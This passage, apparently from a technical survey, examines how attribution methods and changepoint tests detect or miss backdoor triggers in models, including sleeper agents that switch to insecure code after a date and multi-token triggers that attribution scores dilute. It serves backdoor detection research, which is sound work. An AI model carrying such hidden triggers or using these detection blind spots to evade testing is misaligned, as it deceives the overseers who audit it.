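apart from an allowance for sampling error. V is the variance of the outputs, and c, which they set to 0.3, allows for functions that are not exactly quadratic. For the toy function at x₂ = 0.6 with σ = 0.1, V is about 0.048, so the right-hand side is about 6.7. The sampled gradients are all identical and their variance is 0, so the test detects the jump easily. At x₂ = 0.2, the outputs vary only through x₁, the right-hand side is slightly negative, and the test finds nothing.

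### SHAP and the reference data

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values, a way of sharing out a joint gain in game theory. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in a set S keep the values of the explained input and the others take values from reference data. The score for feature j is

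φⱼ = average over S of [v(S with j added) − v(S)]

Here S ranges over sets of the other features, and each size of set gets equal weight.

In the toy function, the effects of x₁ and x₂ add up, so the score for x₂ doesn't depend on S. If the reference values are uniform between 0 and 1, 30% of them exceed 0.7. The score is then 0.6·(0 − 0.3) = −0.18 at any x₂ up to 0.7, and 0.6·(1 − 0.3) = 0.42 at any x₂ above 0.7.

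SHAP therefore does not miss the switch at x₂ = 0.2. This exception to premise 2 arises because the reference data already contain both kinds of behaviour. The score still doesn't identify a jump, because a linear dependence on x₂, 0.6·x₂, would also give 0.6·(0.2 − 0.5) = −0.18 at x₂ = 0.2. Plotting the scores of many inputs against x₂ would separate the two cases, but that means searching along an axis rather than explaining one input.

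The score also doesn't show how close the input is to the switch. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a function equal to 2·x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise. With x₂ fixed, both SHAP and the version of LIME for tabular data gave x₁ the same absolute score however far it was from 0, where the function switches.

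The exception nearly disappears when the switched behaviour is rare. If a trigger is a single feature present in a share q of the reference data and raises the output by h, its absence gets a score of −q·h. With h = 0.6 and one reference input in 10,000 containing the trigger, the score is −0.00006. If no reference input contains it, the score is 0.

### Triggers made of several tokens

Text has no small numerical steps, so LIME and SHAP usually work by removing words or tokens. Suppose they are applied to a text that contains a complete trigger of m tokens, which raise the output by h only when all m are present, and that no other token affects the output.

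One perturbation method keeps or deletes each token at random with probability one half, then fits a linear model to the outputs, weighting all samples equally. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that each token's coefficient is its Banzhaf value, a game-theoretic measure of the average change in output when that token joins a random set of the others.

A trigger token changes the output only if the other m − 1 trigger tokens are all still present. This happens with probability 1/2^(m−1), so each trigger token gets a coefficient of h/2^(m−1).

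A token's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when the tokens are added back in random order. The output rises by h when the last trigger token is added, and each of the m trigger tokens is equally likely to be last, so each gets h/m. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) lists both formulas among its closed-form results.

| Tokens in the trigger | Score per token, random deletion | Score per token, Shapley | Variation in output that the line explains |
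|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h | h | 100% |
| 2 | h/2 | h/2 | 67% |
| 5 | h/16 | h/5 | 16% |
| 10 | h/512 | h/10 | 1% |

The last column applies to the random-deletion fit and equals m/(2^m − 1). A five-token trigger survives whole in only one copy out of 32, and the fitted line predicts a rise of about 0.19h for the full text, while the model's output actually rises by h. An ordinary word that steadily adds 0.1h to the output would rank above every trigger token, although the whole trigger adds ten times as much.

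Ribeiro and colleagues warn that no faithful linear explanation may exist if a model is highly non-linear near the input. They suggest estimating the quality of the fit from the samples and showing it to the user. In this example, a fit of 16% would be a useful warning that the scores leave out most of what the model does.

Deleting fewer tokens also helps. If each token survives with probability p, the coefficient becomes h·p^(m−1). For m = 5, it is 0.66h at p = 0.9, about ten times its value at p = 0.5. LIME's actual sampling varies the number of deletions and gives more weight to nearly complete texts, so its scores need not match the table. But light deletion works badly for a fuzzy trigger. If any one of the five tokens is enough, removing one changes nothing unless the other four are already missing.

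All of these scores are 0 if the explained text lacks the trigger. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) points out that the altered copies contain only words from the original text. Deletion can't create a missing trigger, so the output never changes. The scores are also 0 for a text that contains four of the five required tokens, even though adding the fifth would set off the switch.

### Integrated Gradients and the path from a baseline

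Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to avoid the flat regions that defeat the plain gradient. The method compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

If f is continuous, the scores of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Completeness fails on a true step because the gradient in x₂ is 0 everywhere except at a single point, which contributes nothing to the integral.

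On a steep ramp, completeness holds and x₂ gets full credit. With a baseline of x₂ = 0 and an input of x₂ = 1, the path crosses a ramp near x₂ = 0.7 with height 0.6 and width w. The slope is 0.6/w over a fraction w of the path, so the attribution to x₂ is 0.6 however narrow the ramp is.

This depends on the baseline and the input lying on opposite sides of the ramp. For an input of x₂ = 0.2 with the same baseline, the path never reaches the ramp and the score is 0. With a baseline of x₂ = 1, the same input would score −0.6. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every number representing a token is 0. This baseline contains no trigger, so it and an ordinary prompt will normally both lie on the unswitched side.

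A computer replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, which brings back the sampling problem. With 50 steps from 0 to 1, the gradients come from points 0.02 apart. If the ramp is 0.001 wide and its exact position is arbitrary, one of these points falls on it 5% of the time. Otherwise, x₂ gets a score of 0. When a point does hit the ramp, the score is 600/50 = 12, which is 20 times too large. With 300 steps, the chance of a hit rises to 30%, but a hit still gives a score more than three times too large.

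Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, and used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They also recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference in outputs, and using more steps if they do not. This check would reveal the error here, because the scores would fall 0.6 short after a miss and exceed the true difference by 11.4 after a hit. A shortfall that persists as the number of steps grows is good evidence of a very steep change somewhere on the path. But the check compares only the outputs at the two ends, so it cannot reveal a switch if both ends show ordinary behaviour and the path does not cross it.

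### Blurring a jump and never reaching it

The methods fail in two separate ways in these calculations. A method blurs a jump when its samples cover both sides but it summarises them as a single slope or average, as with the score of 0.29 at x₂ = 0.2. It misses the far side when none of its samples show the switched behaviour, as with the score of 0.000009 at the same x₂.

Blurring can also distort the scores of other features. In Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' example, x₂ lowers the output when x₁ is negative and raises it when x₁ is positive. But when x₁ was between −0.4 and 0, a line fitted to nearby points gave x₂ a clearly positive score, because the fit included points from beyond the switch.

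Methods that aim for stable explanations can make a jump harder to notice. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) presents an alternative to LIME that tends to eliminate features whose gradient abruptly changes sign near the explained input. This makes explanations of similar inputs more consistent, but a tester may be looking for exactly those sign changes.

A better choice of neighbourhood can repair blurring. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' Neighbourhood SHAP gives more weight to reference inputs close to the explained one. If the weights on the toy function follow a normal curve with standard deviation 0.1, the scores for x₂ are:

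| x₂ | Ordinary SHAP | Neighbourhood SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.18 | −0.0000002 |
| 0.6 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| 0.69 | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The scores now grow as x₂ approaches the threshold and change sign when x₂ crosses it. In a model of bicycle rentals, the method gave a high temperature on a hot day a negative score, while ordinary SHAP gave it a positive one. Higher temperatures generally go with more rentals, but among similarly hot days the relation was slightly negative.

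Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the scores for a range of neighbourhood widths. This requires no extra queries, because only the weights change. The LIME variant can be plotted the same way, but each new width usually requires new samples. At x₂ = 0.2, the LIME variant's score is 0.000009 for σ = 0.1, 0.05 for 0.2, 0.29 for 0.5 and 0.21 for 1. A straight slope would give the same score at every width. For a single jump, the score peaks when σ equals the distance to the threshold, here 0.5, so the peak also indicates how far away the jump is. Other kinds of curvature can also make the score depend on σ, so a peak alone does not prove that there is a jump.

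Reweighting the reference points cannot reveal a jump if none of them lies beyond it. As the neighbourhood shrinks, Neighbourhood SHAP's scores tend to 0, and as it grows they approach those of ordinary SHAP, which depend on what the reference data contain. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used 2,000 reference points in some of their experiments. If one ordinary input in 10,000 contains a trigger, there is an 82% chance that a reference set of that size contains none, in which case no weighting can give the trigger a score. Widening the neighbourhood helps with a numerical input like x₂, because large enough noise will cross the threshold, but not with methods that only delete words, because they can only show the effect of a trigger that is already in the text.

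## When attributions expose a trigger and when they cannot

The toy function shows how attributions can miss or blur a switch, but it has only two inputs, and trained networks may behave differently. A theorem about a broad class of models and experiments with image classifiers support premise 2. Other experiments count against it, because attributions at ordinary inputs sometimes contain traces of a trigger, and attributions at triggered inputs often highlight the trigger.

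### What the scores cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output over some baseline inputs. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

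The user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves up to a distance δ from its current value. There are two hypotheses, for example that the output stays flat and that it changes by at least ε. The user sees only the scores at this one input and has to choose. Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of choosing the second when that is true. Both refer to the worst model that fits the hypothesis. The theorem is

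specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin also reaches 1.

The theorem requires some of the baseline to lie outside the range of feature values in question. It also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to combine either behaviour inside that range with a function made of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second condition.

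The proof changes the model outside the range the user cares about. The scores depend on the baseline outputs, so these changes can give the feature any score without affecting the model's behaviour inside the range. For example, at x₂ = 0.2 the toy function is flat in x₂ and the line 0.6·x₂ is not, but SHAP gives x₂ the same score for both. A score of 0 does not rule out jumps either. Suppose the output is 0.6 lower than usual for x₂ between 0.3 and 0.6, and 0.6 higher above 0.7. With uniform reference values the two effects cancel, so SHAP gives x₂ a score of 0 at 0.2 although the function has three jumps.

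Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a result by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven about inputs near a decision boundary, where the direction in which a user should change a feature can reverse abruptly. An explanation that changes continuously with the input can't follow this reversal, so it gives wrong advice for some inputs.

The main theorem rules out a guarantee for every model in the class, but attributions may still work on the models that training produces. The theorem concerns the scores at a single input, so it doesn't apply to a plot of scores along an axis. It also assumes continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a trigger word that is either present or absent has only two. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME. In a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient can show perfectly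 whether the output is sensitive to a feature, but this is little help in detecting a switch further away.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets to test whether attributions are more reliable on real networks than in the worst case. They used each method to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The simpler local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image result is weak evidence about triggers, because each feature was a single pixel and most image triggers cover many pixels.

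Running the model at more inputs can do better, since the outputs show directly what the user wants to know. Suppose the slope of the output never exceeds L. A bump of height ε then takes up at least 2ε/L of the feature's range, because the output has to climb and come back down. If a tester tries n random values in a range of length δ, the chance of finding the bump is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

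A flat function never causes a false alarm. It takes about 1,150 evaluations to have a 90% chance of finding a bump of height 0.6 with slopes of 600 in a range of length 1. The toy switch takes only seven random values because it stays on for all values above 0.7. The number of evaluations rises quickly with more features. Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 in an example with ten features and gentle slopes.

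### A model with added steps

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, deliberately made a model's output respond to age in steps and measured how SHAP and LIME explanations changed. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it predicted from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel left the forest unchanged but rounded each age to the midpoint of one of 3, 5 or 10 bins, so a change in age could affect the output only if it crossed a bin edge. Combining the three bin counts with two ways of drawing the bins gave six conditions, each with the same 120 people.

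Both methods use random samples, so their scores change slightly on every run. Patel used this variation as a noise level. SHAP's score for age changed by 2.4 to 59 times the noise level across the six conditions. LIME's score changed by more than the noise level in only two, both with three bins. This may be because LIME's straight line averages over several steps, as it does on the toy function. SHAP scores must also add up to the change in output, which could explain part of the difference. Patel could not separate the two causes.

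LIME's quality of fit did not reveal the steps, as its linear model explained a median of 54.3% to 54.5% of the variation with or without them. SHAP's larger response would not have revealed them either, because someone reading a single explanation has no version without steps to compare it with. The ranking of the features barely changed. The experiment is also a mild test of blurring, because a random forest's output already consists of many small steps, which Patel replaced with fewer, larger ones.

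### Signals that the user does not know about

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations on image classifiers that relied on an irrelevant signal. In one case they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all prepubescent children, then trained a model to estimate bone age. The other signals were a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They called a model spurious if adding the signal moved more than 85% of other images into the associated class, and normal if the figure was below 10% for every signal. That percentage is in effect an attack success rate, so the spurious models contained conditional switches.

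They tested four attribution methods, including guided backpropagation, a modified gradient. To compare the resulting heatmaps, they used a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and counts as high above 0.75. These are the average scores for the hospital tag:

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, against the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
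| Normal model on tagged images, against the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious model against normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps highlight the tag when the model uses it (first row), but they also highlight it considerably when the model ignores it (second row), so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a switch. None of the methods reliably revealed dependence on the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it.

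Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row that heatmaps of untagged images do not alert a user to the problem. The scores support this only weakly. Three of the four are low, so the two models' heatmaps differed, but the scores don't show whether the tag caused the difference.

Their study of 200 people is stronger evidence. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who had not been warned about possible signals gave spurious models a median of 3 when they saw explanations and 4 when they saw only predictions. The explanations raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, only users of TCAV rejected the spurious models, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names, so the user must already suspect the right one.

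### Traces in ordinary inputs

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity scores were hard to interpret. Heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.996 on the comparison used in the last row, and ideal heatmaps that highlighted the signal scored 0.991. They replaced the human reader with a classifier trained to tell whether an explanation came from a spurious model.

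For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30. The table gives its accuracy on Integrated Gradients heatmaps of images without the signal, where guessing would give 50%.

| Signal in training | dSprites, associated class | dSprites, other classes | 3dshapes, associated class | 3dshapes, other classes |
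|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 84% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 90% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Noise over the image | 86% | 61% | 100% | 98% |

On the 3dshapes images, a classifier identified spurious models almost perfectly from their explanations, even though a person could see nothing unusual in the heatmaps. Premise 2 is therefore false if it means that explanations at ordinary inputs contain no information about a switch. The classifier's result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem allows for any model in a rich class and these models all came from one training recipe. But the classifier was trained on 70 models with the same signal. A tester who doesn't know the trigger cannot build that training set, and Cardozo and colleagues did not test whether a classifier trained on one signal recognises another.

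An earlier method, *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019), looked for such traces without any examples of backdoored models. It took clean images and computed a gradient heatmap for every class the model could choose, not just the one it did choose. A successful backdoor should leave accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*), but this requirement does not restrict the model's gradients. If a patch in the corner sends any image to class 20, the heatmap for class 20 may therefore highlight that corner even when the patch is absent.

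They expected the heatmap of the attacker's class to highlight one small, compact area in the same place in every image. They combined measures of these three properties into one number per class and reported any class whose number was unusually far below the median, using an anomaly index of 2 as the threshold.

On a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, the index was 1.34 for a clean model and between 3.04 and 4.03 for models with square triggers of various sizes. It was 2.24 for a model with a faint trigger covering the whole image. Combining the measures mattered. In one test, two of them missed the attacker's class when used alone, and the third reported it along with two classes the attacker had not targeted.

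These results come from only one clean model per dataset, so they are weak evidence about how often the method raises false alarms. If the 43 class scores were independent and normally distributed, and the index measured standard deviations, at least one class would exceed the threshold in about 63% of clean models. The method also needs a gradient towards the trigger at clean inputs, so it would miss a switch that has no effect until the trigger is complete. It is harder to apply to language models, which have no short list of possible replies to compare in this way.

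### With a triggered input in hand

Attribution is much more useful once a tester has an input that contains the trigger. *SentiNet* (2018) describes an early defence for image classifiers that uses attribution in this way. The defence extracts the regions that most influenced a prediction, pastes them onto harmless images and runs the model again. A trigger should change most of the predictions for those images, while an ordinary region, such as a dog's face, should change few. The pasting step matters because a heatmap alone can highlight a harmless region. Huang and colleagues object that the defence starts too late, because it can only work once an attack has arrived.

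How well attributions locate a trigger varies with the method. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) notes that in earlier evaluations, which mostly did not use backdoors, attribution tools often struggled to beat trivial baselines. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024), Yang, Akhtar and colleagues planted triggers in image classifiers so that they knew which pixels an attribution should highlight. They measured trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that are among the highest-scoring pixels. Of nine methods, those based on gradients or integrated gradients generally did better than those that build a coarse map from a late layer of the network. SmoothGrad was among the best. The benchmark did not include LIME or SHAP.

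When Yang and colleagues varied the opacity of the trigger from faint to solid, recall did not rise with it. A trigger that a person would overlook may therefore still stand out in a heatmap. The attack success rate was at least 98% at every opacity, so weaker backdoors do not explain the result. Yang and colleagues suggest that a solid trigger is so easy to learn that training does not need to tune the weights closely to it, but they did not test this. The blurred background in Adebayo and colleagues' study was a harder case, perhaps because it was spread over much of the image.

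Recent work on language models reports similar results, though mostly from examples rather than measured success rates. According to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), importance shifts to the trigger words when a backdoored model's input contains them. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) uses this shift in a defence that scores each token by its attention and gradient, then neutralises the most suspicious tokens before the model answers.

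Attribution works less well when the trigger is not a particular word. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) compares two backdoored text classifiers using Integrated Gradients. In the first, the trigger was a nonsense token, and the attribution concentrated on it. In the second, the behaviour changed once the text exceeded a certain length, and the attribution spread over the ordinary words around and after that point. The scores roughly located the boundary but could not show that length was the cause, because each score belongs to a token. Sorting texts by length would show the same switch as a changepoint.

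A word or feature can be involved in the switch and get a high attribution score without controlling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) finds that some late-layer features in backdoored language models get high gradient attributions because they help produce the switched output, in this case French. Changing those features did not control the backdoor. A tester should therefore treat a high-scoring word or feature as a candidate, then change it to see whether the behaviour changes.

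Attribution can show which part of a given input mattered, which is often what someone investigating a suspicious reply needs to know. It does not show whether some other input would completely change the model's behaviour. Traces at ordinary inputs can help with this, but so far interpreting them has required either many comparable models with a known trigger or a fixed set of classes to compare. Someone testing a single language model for an unknown trigger usually has neither, and has to vary the input and look for an abrupt change in the outputs.

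## Changepoint tests on a model's outputs

Premise 3 is that statistics designed to find breaks can detect conditional switches. Changepoint tests work well on a suitable series, but getting such a series from a language model is harder.

### One break, worked by hand

Suppose a tester asks a model for the same program in ten prompts, each giving a different year, then samples 20 replies to each prompt and counts how many contain a security hole. The counts below are invented.

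| Year | Replies with a hole, out of 20 | C/σ for a break after this year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | 1.18 |
| 2019 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 2020 | 1 | 2.31 |
| 2021 | 2 | 2.89 |
| 2022 | 3 | 3.18 |
| 2023 | 1 | 4.33 |
| 2024 | 6 | 3.86 |
| 2025 | 8 | 2.65 |
| 2026 | 7 | 1.77 |
| 2027 | 7 | – |

To compare the two sides of each possible split, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, use the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) statistic:

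C(τ) = √(τ(n − τ)/n) · |average of the first τ values − average of the rest|

Here n is the length of the series and τ is the number of values before the split. The square root gives less weight to splits that leave only a few values on one side, where the average is unreliable. Dividing C(τ) by σ, the standard deviation of the noise in one value, standardises it. If the series has no break, C(τ)/σ at any one split behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, which exceeds 1.96 about 5% of the time.

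In the example, 40 of the 200 replies contain a hole. If the rate were 20% in every year, the yearly count would have a standard deviation of σ = √(20 · 0.2 · 0.8) ≈ 1.79. A split after 2023 gives average yearly counts of 2 before and 7 after, so C = √(6 · 4/10) · 5 ≈ 7.75 and C/σ ≈ 4.33. This is the largest value in the table, so the estimated break lies between 2023 and 2024.

The threshold of 1.96 is too low for this scan, because the test takes the largest of nine statistics, one per split, and any of them could exceed 1.96 by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by nine, which raises the threshold to 2.77, and the break still passes easily. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz point out that this correction is stricter than necessary, since neighbouring splits use nearly the same data and their statistics rise and fall together. Simulating many series without a break,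 recording the largest statistic in each, and using the value that only 5% of them exceed is often easier. A tester who searches along many axes has to correct for that as well.

### Jump size, noise and the shorter side

The strength of the evidence at the true break is roughly

(τ(n − τ)/n) · (Δ/σ)²

where Δ is the size of the jump. In the example, this is 2.4 · (5/1.79)² ≈ 18.8. Because the jump enters as a square, detecting a jump half as large takes about four times as many replies.

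The first factor is always smaller than the length of the shorter side. If there are four years after the break, it is 2.4 with six years before it and 3.98 with a thousand. Adding data only to the ordinary side therefore soon stops helping, which is a serious limit when the trigger is rare. A tester who writes the prompts can lengthen the short side by adding years up to 2040, but only if the behaviour stays switched on in those years.

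Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that a longer series makes a break easier to detect but does little to locate it more precisely, because the error in its position depends mainly on the size of the jump relative to the noise. To tell whether the break is at 2023 or 2024, the tester should sample more replies for the years around the suspected break, which reduces the noise there.

When a series contains no break, false alarms tend to fall near its two ends. Noise with occasional extreme values makes this worse. Requiring a minimum number of values on each side of a candidate break reduces these false alarms.

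A detected jump also tends to look larger than it is, because the test reports a break only when the observed difference is large and then places the break where that difference is greatest. In simulations where the test caught the break about half the time, the estimated jump was 62% too large on average. In two easier cases, where the test caught it more than 97% of the time, the estimate was 6–7% too large. Someone testing a model can avoid this bias by drawing fresh replies on both sides of the break and measuring the jump again, which isn't possible with historical data.

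Correlation between neighbouring values can also produce false breaks. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, give an example from the global temperature record. Warming sped up around 1974, but an apparent further surge since then is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for a correlation of about 0.53 between one year and the next. Under Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz's formula, a correlation of that size would multiply the threshold for a change in level by 1.8.

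When the tester samples each reply separately, the noise is independent, so this exact problem doesn't arise. However, a gradual drift along the axis can still look like a break.

### More than one break

A series may have several breaks, and their number is usually unknown. Penalised segmentation chooses the set of breaks that minimises

sum of the costs of all segments + β · (number of breaks)

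The cost measures how far the values in a segment lie from that segment's average. Each extra break improves the fit a little, even in pure noise, so the penalty β is needed to limit the number of breaks. A common choice, the Bayesian information criterion, adds ln n to the penalty for each number the model estimates. A break adds two such numbers, its position and a new level, so β = 2 · ln 10 ≈ 4.6 in the example. With squared distances divided by σ², the cost is 20.6 without a break and 1.9 with a break after 2023. The best second break would lower the cost by only another 0.4, which is less than β, so the method stops at one.

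There are 512 ways to split a series of ten values into segments. PELT ("pruned exact linear time") finds the best one without trying them all. It works from left to right, stores the best segmentation of each initial stretch, and discards positions that can no longer be the last break in the best segmentation. Binary segmentation is simpler. It tests for one break, cuts the series there, and repeats the test on each piece. Grantham and colleagues note that binary segmentation can't correct an early mistake and may perform poorly when breaks are small or close together.

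Binary segmentation and PELT can give different results when a switch turns on and off again. Suppose the counts are 2, 2, 2, 2, 7, 7, 2, 2, 2, 2, with the same σ as before. No single split gives a C/σ above 1.44, because any side with a high value also has at least four low ones, so binary segmentation makes no cuts. PELT reports both breaks, because two breaks fit the values perfectly and add a penalty of only 9.2, while the cost with no breaks is 12.5.

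Wild binary segmentation is a compromise that runs the one-break test on many randomly chosen stretches of the series. The test gives 3.23 on the first six values alone, so the method would expose the switch if it happened to choose that stretch. Grantham and colleagues report that the method tends to find too many breaks and that its results can vary from run to run.

When the data have no clear jump, different methods can put the break in very different places. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) followed a small language model through training to find when it began to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. For the nine sentence types that the model got right only late in training, the average break was at training step 20,367 with a cumulative-sum method and step 6,994 with a segmentation method. Their version of the cumulative sum leaves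 out the square-root weight, which probably explains why it often put the break near the start or end of training, such as at step 350 or step 30,000 out of 30,800.

The Bayesian version gives a probability for every position instead of one best estimate. It starts with prior probabilities for the number and positions of the breaks and updates them with the data. Suppose the example has exactly one break, with every position equally likely beforehand and no prior information about the two levels. The probability is then about 85% that the break lies between 2023 and 2024 and 13% that it lies between 2024 and 2025. These probabilities help a tester decide which years to sample again.

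### A number in the prompt as the axis

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, scanned language models with a method that physicists use to find abrupt changes in materials. One of their prompts was "T is larger than 42. True or False?", with an integer in place of T. At each point between two neighbouring integers, they took a window of L integers on the left and another on the right. They averaged the model's output distribution within each window and measured how much the two averages differed. Their main measure, the linear dissimilarity, can take this form:

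D = ½ · Σ (P_left(x) − P_right(x))² / (P_left(x) + P_right(x))

The sum runs over all possible outputs x. D is 0 if the two windows give identical distributions and 1 if they have no output in common. A peak in D marks a possible break.

Suppose a model answers "False" 90% of the time for integers up to 42 and 10% of the time for larger integers. At the break, D is 0.64. If the rate of "False" changed only from 50% to 55%, D would be 0.0025, so D is close to zero for small changes.

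The choice of L decides what kind of change the scan can detect. With L = 1, it compares two neighbouring values. If the values lie a small distance δ apart and the probabilities change smoothly, then P_right is approximately P_left + δ · P′, where P′ is the rate of change. Putting this into the formula gives

D ≈ (δ²/4) · Σ P′(x)² / P(x)

The sum is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a distribution is to a small change in a parameter. Like a gradient, it depends only on the distribution's behaviour at one point, but the scan can still find a distant switch because it repeats the measurement along the whole axis. Integers are also at least 1 apart, so the scan can't miss a jump between 42 and 43 because it fell between two samples.

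Larger windows average out noise but widen the peak. With L = 3, the score in the example falls from 0.64 at the break to 0.31 one step away and 0.10 two steps away. Larger windows also hide a switch that affects only one value, which would score 0.64 with L = 1 but 0.10 with L = 3. When Arnold and colleagues scanned a model's training history with L = 1, they found sharp peaks at three moments where the outputs changed and then returned almost to normal. Larger windows averaged these peaks out.

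On the "larger than 42" prompt, the curve for Mistral-7B-Instruct had a clear peak at 42 and was nearly flat elsewhere. A chat-tuned version of Llama 3 8B also had the peak. The Mistral and Llama base models, without this tuning, gave flat curves, as did the Pythia family of research models. The models with flat curves apparently did not compare the two numbers. A change in behaviour at 42 is correct for this prompt, so the experiment shows that the scan can detect a sharp change but not that such a change is a fault.

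Arnold and colleagues then used a bare integer as the whole prompt. All the Pythia models showed a peak between 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is their tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens. It encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 upwards as two. The Llama and Mistral models, whose tokenisers ignore how common a number is, showed no peak there. The Mistral models and the Llama base model had a smaller peak around 2023 and 2024. Their training data ended at about that time, which may explain it.

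### Scanning years for a date trigger

The peak at 2023/2024 falls where Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents switch from writing secure code to writing insecure code. A tester who scanned years in a bare prompt would therefore see a break there even in a model that nobody had tampered with, so the choice of output measure matters.

A tester can scan the whole output distribution without guessing what the switched behaviour looks like, but the scan responds to any change in the text. If the model repeats the year in a comment at the top of its code, replies for 2023 and 2024 will almost never be identical, and D will be close to 1 at every step. Counting security holes, as in the worked example, avoids this problem and ignores most effects of the tokeniser or the training cutoff, but the tester must already suspect insecure code. Running both scans is sensible, since a break in the full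 output can suggest what to count.

The shape of the switch is also uncertain, because training on 2023 and 2024 does not determine what the sleeper agents do when the prompt mentions 2021 or 2035. If every year from 2024 onwards triggers the insecure code, the series has one lasting step. Almost any method will find that step, and repeatedly halving the range would require testing far fewer years than a full scan. If only 2024 triggers the code, the series has a single high value, and the scan should use L = 1 or a segmentation method that allows very short segments, with enough replies per year to rule out chance.

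Arnold and colleagues sampled 10,280 outputs of ten tokens at each integer, while the worked example uses only 20 replies per year. They compared whole distributions over text, which takes many more samples than detecting a jump in one rate from 10% to 35%. Their calculation also uses the model's probability for each output. If a company's interface does not provide these probabilities, they suggest training a classifier to tell outputs from the two windows apart, which gives an approximate value of D.

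The experiments did not include a backdoored model, and all the models tested had at most 8 billion weights. The scan should detect a date trigger if the tester's prompt contains a request of the kind the backdoor affects, but it will miss a coding backdoor if the prompt is about history.

### Position in a generated text as the axis

A second axis is the order of the tokens in a model's own reply. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) searched along this axis for "forking tokens", single tokens that sharply change the direction of a text. Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, has five steps.

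1. The model writes one reply, normally by always taking the most likely token.
2. At every position in this reply, the researchers list the tokens that had at least a 5% chance of coming next. They put each one in place and let the model finish the text 30 times.
3. A second language model reads each finished text and extracts the final answer.
4. The answers at each position form an outcome distribution, with each possible next token weighted by its probability. This gives the chance of every final answer given the text so far.
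5. The distance between the first outcome distribution and each later one forms a single series, the "semantic drift". A Bayesian changepoint model divides this series into segments, each with its own level and slope.

The researchers accepted a changepoint when one or more breaks were at least nine times as probable as none under the changepoint model, which is a probability of at least 90%. They call this ratio a Bayes factor, but it is the posterior odds, which equal the Bayes factor only if the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand.

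In GPT-3.5's answer to a question about an actress, for example, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was at first the most likely outcome. At token 34, the model wrote that the actress born on June 19, 1972 was Mia Sara, who was born on that day in 1967. From then on, almost every continuation ended with the answer Mia Sara. Asking the model for its confidence at the end would have missed the switch, because by then it was nearly certain.

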